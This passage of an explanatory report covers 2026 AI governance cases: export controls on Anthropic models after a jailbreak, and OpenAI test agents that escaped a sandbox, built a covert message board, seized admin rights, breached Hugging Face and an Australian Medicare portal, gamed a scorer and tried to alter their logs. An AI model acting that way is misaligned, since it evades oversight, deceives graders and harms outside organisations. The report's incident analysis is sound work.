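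Whatever the courts decide, they will not settle who controls a model that the military uses but did not build, because another developer's model would raise the same question. The developer's training shapes what a model will refuse. The military can test for refusals in advance, but not in every situation a war might produce, so it may discover some only when it gives the order. A model that never refuses would also be risky, because a refusal might prevent a mistake like the Patriot shootings, in which software led crews to fire when they should have held back.

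Who controls a model also matters after something goes wrong. During the case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government use, after delivery, although the court still gave weight to the possibility of updates. If Anthropic cannot access the deployed model, it probably also cannot stop a misbehaving agent built on it or read the agent's records on a classified network. The military would have to do both itself, with a model it did not train. The reporting process that a Department of War official is designing for the White House task force would not solve this problem, because it carries information only from AI companies to the government.

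## Governments restrict a new model: ChatGPT in Italy, and Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department worried that the company's two newest models were too widely available, and barred all foreigners worldwide from using them. Italy's data-protection authority had similarly halted ChatGPT in 2023, four months after its release. Neither government had a law written for restricting new AI models, so each used the closest existing law.

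### Italy halts ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" and was surprised by how popular it became. On 20 March 2023 a bug caused a breach of users' personal data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports about the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Because a chatbot has to process whatever its users type, OpenAI could hardly comply without blocking the service there. It did block the service, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

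The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use anyone's personal data, and it must tell people how it uses their data. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on text that mentioned many people who had never dealt with the company. Il Foglio (2023) observed that the order reminded the public that Europe already had rules for AI in its data-protection law.

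The Garante's president signed the order alone, under a procedure for cases too urgent for a meeting, and the four-member board ratified it on 8 April. On a mailing list of Nexa, a Turin research centre, Carlo Blengino objected that the order contained no explanation of the urgency. His objection was reasonable, since the bug was already ten days old and the authority's other objections had applied since the launch.

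OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions and gave the company until 30 April to meet the first seven. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, and let people object to that use even if they had never used ChatGPT. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations. It also had to ask users their age, and let people correct false statements ChatGPT made about them, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. The last two conditions, a plan for proper age checks and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had deadlines in May.

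The service returned at the end of April, about four weeks after the order. The condition about false statements suggests that the Garante understood one weakness of the model: it made things up, and even its developer might not be able to correct it. But none of the conditions concerned what ChatGPT could do or whether it was dangerous. The order did not help teachers worried about homework or banks worried about convincing fraudulent emails, because a data-protection authority has no power over either problem. The first age check was very weak because it relied on whatever age the user typed.

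In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging among other things that the company had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it, had trained its models before identifying a legal basis, and had not run the publicity campaign as ordered. OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante was the wrong authority. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI's main office was in Ireland, and the Irish authority had formally recognised it as such in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened the penalty case. The Garante argued that the violations were complete by then, but the court held that the Garante should still have handed over the case because it had not yet reached a final decision.

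The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, as PPC Land pointed out, so the ruling does not show that the Garante was wrong in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the temporary halt with bringing about concrete changes within weeks to a product used by hundreds of millions of people, whereas the fine took 19 months and was overturned. The Garante also banned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in 2025, and the Forum describes that ban as still in force.

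### Claude Mythos Preview and the voluntary framework

The Information reported that in April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, with selected partners but did not release it to the public. Using such a model to find a flaw in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as it is to the bank. Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start.

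American officials knew about the model for weeks before they restricted anything. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that from about late April it worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and the national security agencies on what became an executive order. President Trump signed it on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

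The order gave the Treasury a surprisingly large role. It was to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to set up a clearinghouse that would confirm newly found software flaws and coordinate their repair. CISA was also to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. So the first official plan was partly to widen access to these models, on the assumption that attackers would soon have similar ones.

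The order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for new models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to qualify. The order stated that this part did not authorise compulsory licences for releasing models. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if developers declined to join, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks.

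### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, seven weeks before the framework's deadline, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for everyone, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. It said none had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards and unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

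Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

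At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everybody that evening.

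Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for Americans too, although the letter did not require this, because it saw no other way to obey an order that took effect at once. The suspension was not a response to a fault Anthropic had found itself. The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and users got Fable back on 1 July.

### Export law applied to a chatbot

Commerce normally uses such letters, called "is-informed" letters, to tell a company that it needs a licence to sell to a particular buyer. For example, it has told makers of chip equipment that they need a licence for certain Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters are fairly routine and always private, but that none had ever been so broad.

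The letter had two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

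Both grounds required a broad reading of the law. Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model. They send questions over the internet to a computer that Anthropic controls, and get answers back. Commerce had advised in three published opinions, the latest from 2014, that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought existing law did not cover it. A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services was also an odd basis for shutting out Canadian civilians. Mayer Brown accepted, however, that the fear of foreign military use had some support in the public record, given what the models could reportedly do.

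Within a week, members of Congress questioned the order in a letter that called it a significant new use of export powers (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once Anthropic's models returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

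### What officials knew

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, answered questions about the order before a House committee in July. A member of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said this was the job of another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

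Anthropic's own tests suggest that officials misjudged the finding. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic wanted this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the report, so they could repeat the tests. The government has not published its evidence and may have had other reasons. Still, anyone with the report and a few existing models could have made the comparison in a day or so. Officials should have done it before sending the letter, or at least over the following weekend.

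Anthropic, the company being assessed, says that CAISI's researchers tested its original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that its order had treated as inadequate, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

### How the controls ended

The two sides talked daily. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 trusted companies and federal agencies, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" and wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew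 the rest of the order. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

Anthropic had made one technical change, training a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic considered the weakness minor, but the classifier also blocked more innocent requests from programmers fixing their own code.

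The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, computing power, and prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks. These promises probably mattered at least as much as the classifier. Fixing the one technique in the Amazon report would not have stopped the next one, but the promises gave officials a way to learn about new models and jailbreaks before the public did. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives abilities that existing tools do not, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first criterion.

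### GPT-5.6, by request

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 organisations got access on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

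Accounts differ on who chose the partners. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026), OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer first. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it did not want government control of access to become normal.

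CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

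This was formally true, since the June executive order ruled out compulsory approval. But OpenAI had just watched the government force its main competitor to switch off two models. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. A company that hears this will reasonably treat the next request as an instruction, but unlike Anthropic, it will have no letter to challenge in court.

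| Model | Who acted, and how | When | How the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | The Garante, with a binding order under data-protection law | Four months after release | OpenAI met privacy conditions, and the service returned after about four weeks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The Commerce Department, with a binding letter under export law | Three days after release | Anthropic added a classifier and promised early access; Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days |
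| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Two White House offices, with a request | Before release | CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI released it publicly 13 days after the limited preview |

### The European Commission's new powers

The European Union does have a law written for this purpose, the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give access to it. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a developer that refuses, or that breaks its duties under the Act, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever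 is higher.

The Act avoids the two legal problems that Italy and the United States ran into. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, so a developer can't escape a fine by showing that another country's authority should have handled the case, as OpenAI did in Rome. The Act also regulates models directly, so enforcing it doesn't depend on treating a conversation with a chatbot as an export.

The Act's likely weakness is that it is slow. Officials are expected to gather information, and usually to talk to the developer, before they restrict anything. That suits a risk that builds up over months, but it would have been hard to do in the three days between Fable's launch and the American order. The Commission also has power only over the EU market, so it could not stop someone elsewhere from using a model to attack a European hospital.

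### Was the American order justified?

A government that waits for certainty about a dangerous model may act too late. If a jailbreak really had given anyone with a Fable account Mythos-level hacking ability, criminals could have used it against thousands of organisations within days, and switching the model off afterwards would not have repaired the damage. A halt of a few days mostly inconveniences customers. Knight Capital's losses also support halting first. The warning was also credible, because Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and its researchers therefore had no obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in it.

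This argument supports a short pause while experts check the report. It gives much weaker support to the order Commerce sent, which was aimed at the wrong people. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the order also took away Mythos 5, whose few vetted users already had most of the abilities that the bypass unlocked. Some of them were defending critical infrastructure, and they lost their best tool for two weeks. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the model their company was trying to fix, but it did not apply to American criminals.

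Anthropic's main objection was that a government that recalls a model for one narrow jailbreak could recall any model on the market, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. The company did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a law setting out a transparent process for doing so, "grounded in technical facts".

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Just Security noted this speculation and found no clear reason why Commerce had singled out the company. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion, because it suggests that officials were worried about capable models in general. But punishment remains a possible motive, since OpenAI received a polite request and kept its existing models on sale.

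Five senators raised a different objection on 3 August, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but argued that customers who can't predict when an American model will become unavailable will turn to Chinese ones. They cited a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the June order, which is weak evidence because it reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' choices. The worry is still plausible, particularly for foreign hospitals and banks, which have just learned that Washington can cut off their access on a Friday evening without giving a reason. The senators asked the administration to name the officials who decide such cases, the criteria they use, and how a company can appeal.

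## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: the developer learns last

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, after the American government had tested it. In the same week, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6 with fewer safeguards, but agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion.

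Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, told law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't find out that the agents were its own until 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, and it said so publicly the next day.

### Warnings in May and June

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, on computers with no direct internet access. The agents could still use an internal package server, which supplied ordinary software.

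In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to this server. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach. It tried and failed to fetch them through the package server, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

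At about that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI describes no response to what the team saw.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. They had apparently not discovered that agents had taken administrator rights over the server the day before.

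The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found the unauthorised administrator access, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the server with tighter permissions, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website again.

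OpenAI reports the advice of 27 June but gives no reason for it. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The agents had also written their notes with credentials that OpenAI had given them, so they did not need to break in to write them. After the outage, responders seem to have treated the problem as a software flaw, so they repaired the software, told its maker and carried on. Knight Capital made a similar mistake in 2011, when it corrected one faulty system without asking whether others could fail in the same way.

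The restart on 7 July is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June. OpenAI already knew that its own agents had seized control of an internal server, yet it put agents back on the same kind of test two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Another team had seen the board in May and on-call staff had identified it in June, but the information had not reached the people who might have prevented the restart.

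### What Hugging Face thought it was facing

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had records of more than 17,000 actions and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. They were right, but they did not know which model it used. They suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download, and did not suggest that a developer was testing its own model.

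This reading was sensible, because the intruder had used stolen credentials, copied private data and disguised its commands, and most of the evidence would have looked the same if a criminal had been running the agents. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and advised users to replace theirs, all of which was useful whoever was responsible. The company also arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response (11 July was a Saturday).

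Hugging Face wanted an AI model to read the records so that it could reconstruct the attack quickly. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left its machines. By late July it had reconstructed about 17,600 actions and decoded most of the disguised commands, according to its timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

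In this case the safeguards hindered only the defender, because OpenAI had switched off its own for the test. Fable had returned to the market on 1 July with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic had trained to satisfy the Commerce Department. The classifier may have made refusals more likely, though nobody has shown that it did. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and its disclosure gives no figure for the time it lost. Still, it did not argue against safeguards. It advised other companies to prepare for an emergency by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves, which is good advice for any organisation that can afford the computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models with fewer restrictions.

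### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI thought it might be a victim, so on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems, where agents were breaking in further. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, and identifies it as the moment when OpenAI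 realised that the two incidents were the same.

Hugging Face also told OpenAI that the name of OpenAI's package server appeared in its records, along with the same outside account, so each company had held part of the evidence. OpenAI might have taken much longer to find its part if the agents had not also been active on its own systems on 19 July. That activity set off the alert, though it had played no role in the Hugging Face intrusion.

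| Date | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder | Detection: about 2 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, source unknown | |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to activity in its own systems | |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence | Attribution: 7 days |
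| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | Notification to those affected: same day |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Notification to the public: 1 day |

The detection delay is short because the victim, Hugging Face, detected the break-in itself. No alert from OpenAI's own monitoring led it to the cause until eight days after the break-in. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone knew the cause. The government could have read about OpenAI's role by 21 July, so the delay in notifying it of that role was at most a day.

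The timeline could also start on 26 May, when agents in a different research run used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face accounts. That was more than six weeks before the July intrusion, and OpenAI has found no link between the two.

Hugging Face had shut the agents out, but nobody stopped them at OpenAI during the seven days it took to identify the source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They could instead have entered another company's systems.

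OpenAI had full control of the computers but still needed more than a week to finish stopping the agents. On 20 July its staff blocked ExploitGym, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They reported that they had shut down the research model's whole family by 23 July, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model. On 29 July staff found and shut down another version from the same family. A developer can stop an agent at the source only if the developer knows everywhere the model is running. Wider pauses in training followed in August and September.

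### What the first statements left out

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI left out the number of agents and how much it had depended on Hugging Face to learn what the alert meant.

In August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of AI, published an investigation they had carried out at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face was at first unsure whether the intruder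 had reached customers' data. Its late-July timeline, also quoted by Schneier, reported five affected customer datasets.

OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, but the outside investigators disagreed. They found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task without solving it as intended, but saw a risk that the automated scorer would reject these answers. The agents spent nearly all their effort trying to get the scorer to accept the answers as genuine, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, so their explanation is probably better for the days they studied.

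The difference matters to anyone collecting evidence, because an agent trying to fool a scorer may falsify records. Agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. It also says it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

The largest change in OpenAI's account concerned training. In July it had attributed the incident to a difficult test with reduced safeguards, but in August it reported that related behaviour had developed earlier, during training. Developers train such models partly by rewarding successful attempts at a task, which makes the models more likely to use the same methods again. In one case an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that, over one of the research model's training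 runs, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply.

The test made the problem worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer.

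OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, calls the agents' actions "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, took this as an admission that alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) had failed as much as security had. The evidence on training is suggestive but incomplete, because a rising rate during training doesn't show which rewards caused the rise. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to test this, for example by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

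### Corrections by both companies

On 28 July OpenAI corrected its description of the main model. It had used the term "pre-release model", which suggested a product about to go on sale. It now said the model was a research prototype never intended for release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The second statement was accurate but easy to misread, because GPT-5.6 had taken part and was already on sale. The August report added that on 19 July a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. That model was separate from Astra, and OpenAI does not connect it with the attack on Hugging Face.

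The update also disclosed for the first time that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Modal, a cloud company, had confirmed that the agents reached a program on its platform. Hugging Face had to clarify that the agents had entered through a customer's poorly secured program and had not compromised Modal itself. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI has since alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, most of it found in a wider review, and still considers Hugging Face the most severe case.

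In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure as long as companies date them, because readers can then see what was known and when. OpenAI dated its updates, while Forlini writes that Hugging Face "quietly" made its clarification about Modal.

### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI says in its defence that a research prototype used by only a few staff went wrong under test conditions unlike those of its products. The safeguards on those products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and in later experiments the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also told Hugging Face on the day it learned the truth, worked with it on the investigation and published embarrassing details. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief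 executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Most critics accuse OpenAI of carelessness rather than malice, and the defence only partly answers them. Safeguards on ChatGPT could not protect Hugging Face from agents running without them. A prototype that stays in the laboratory also misses the outside testing that often precedes a public release, so its developer has more reason to watch it closely. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focused on the missed warnings and OpenAI's monitoring and governance. State attorneys general have demanded documents, and California's has sued, calling the attack foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme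 sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody has faced criminal charges and compares the case with the Morris worm. The comparison is imperfect because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged how fast it would spread, whereas nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to leave the test. But it is still fair to ask whether a company should escape consequences because a program, not an employee, chose the target.

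Critics also object to the limits on the outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the sightings in May, the decision of 27 June, most of the model's training and OpenAI's response after the intrusion. Nearly everything public about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. The details are probably true, since they reflect badly on the company, but outsiders can't tell what is missing. For instance, OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents.

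A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and said outside investigators should have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, with a law requiring it if necessary. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

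OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of more of its agents. It claims that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. That may be true, but the test continued after an alert on 27 June, even though the alert reached the right people and they correctly identified its source.

A second change deals more directly with that decision. When a severe alert arrives, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when staff seem to have needed a good reason to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. The rule still depends on what staff count as a false alarm, and during a hacking test they may again decide that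 an agent caught hacking is only doing what it was told to do.

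## Breaches discovered weeks or months later: Australia's health portal and other cases

Hugging Face cut off its intruder within about two days. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not notice an OpenAI agent opening non-public files on one of its websites on 18 June 2026. OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records in August and told the agency by email on 10 September.

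The direct harm was small, but the delays were long, and both the company and the government added to them. Developers found several other incidents in the same way during 2026, when they searched old test records after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the agent did

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to find public information about Australian spending on medicines, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia. The intrusion happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). These details come from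 Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

The agent discovered that it could run commands on the website's server through the public page. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in.

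Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials and source code among the things the agent retrieved, but gives no source for the list. Program files may well contain source code, so only the credentials contradict OpenAI's account. This matters because an intruder with working credentials could return after the agency had repaired the flaw.

The agent needed no account or password, so it left no unfamiliar login for staff to find, which may partly explain why nobody noticed it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

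TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that the agent that targeted the portal might also have affected the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. By the October hearing, the count had reached at least five Australian sites.

### An email to the wrong inbox

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. It waited 30 days before telling anyone in Australia. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", and later admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings.

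Checking first has some merit, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it in mid-September, so any criminal who found it during those 30 days could have used it too. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, later said the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if his figure is exaggerated, a month is a long time to leave a known flaw in a government server.

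OpenAI sent its notice to an address where the public can report security flaws. The email was five paragraphs long and signed "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began dealing with the email at 2:12 p.m. on 11 September, almost 36 hours later.

They then treated it as the report of a "security vulnerability" that it appeared to be. After the weekend, the security team set out to confirm that the vulnerability was real, and the agency's head of cybersecurity told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". Many tips from strangers are wrong, so it was sensible to check, but this sender was reporting that its own AI model had already used the flaw to enter the server. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later explained that his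 colleagues had seen the matter as technical and wanted to tell their technical counterparts. Both sides therefore handled an intrusion as a routine repair. This did not affect the repairs much, since staff were already working on them on 14 September.

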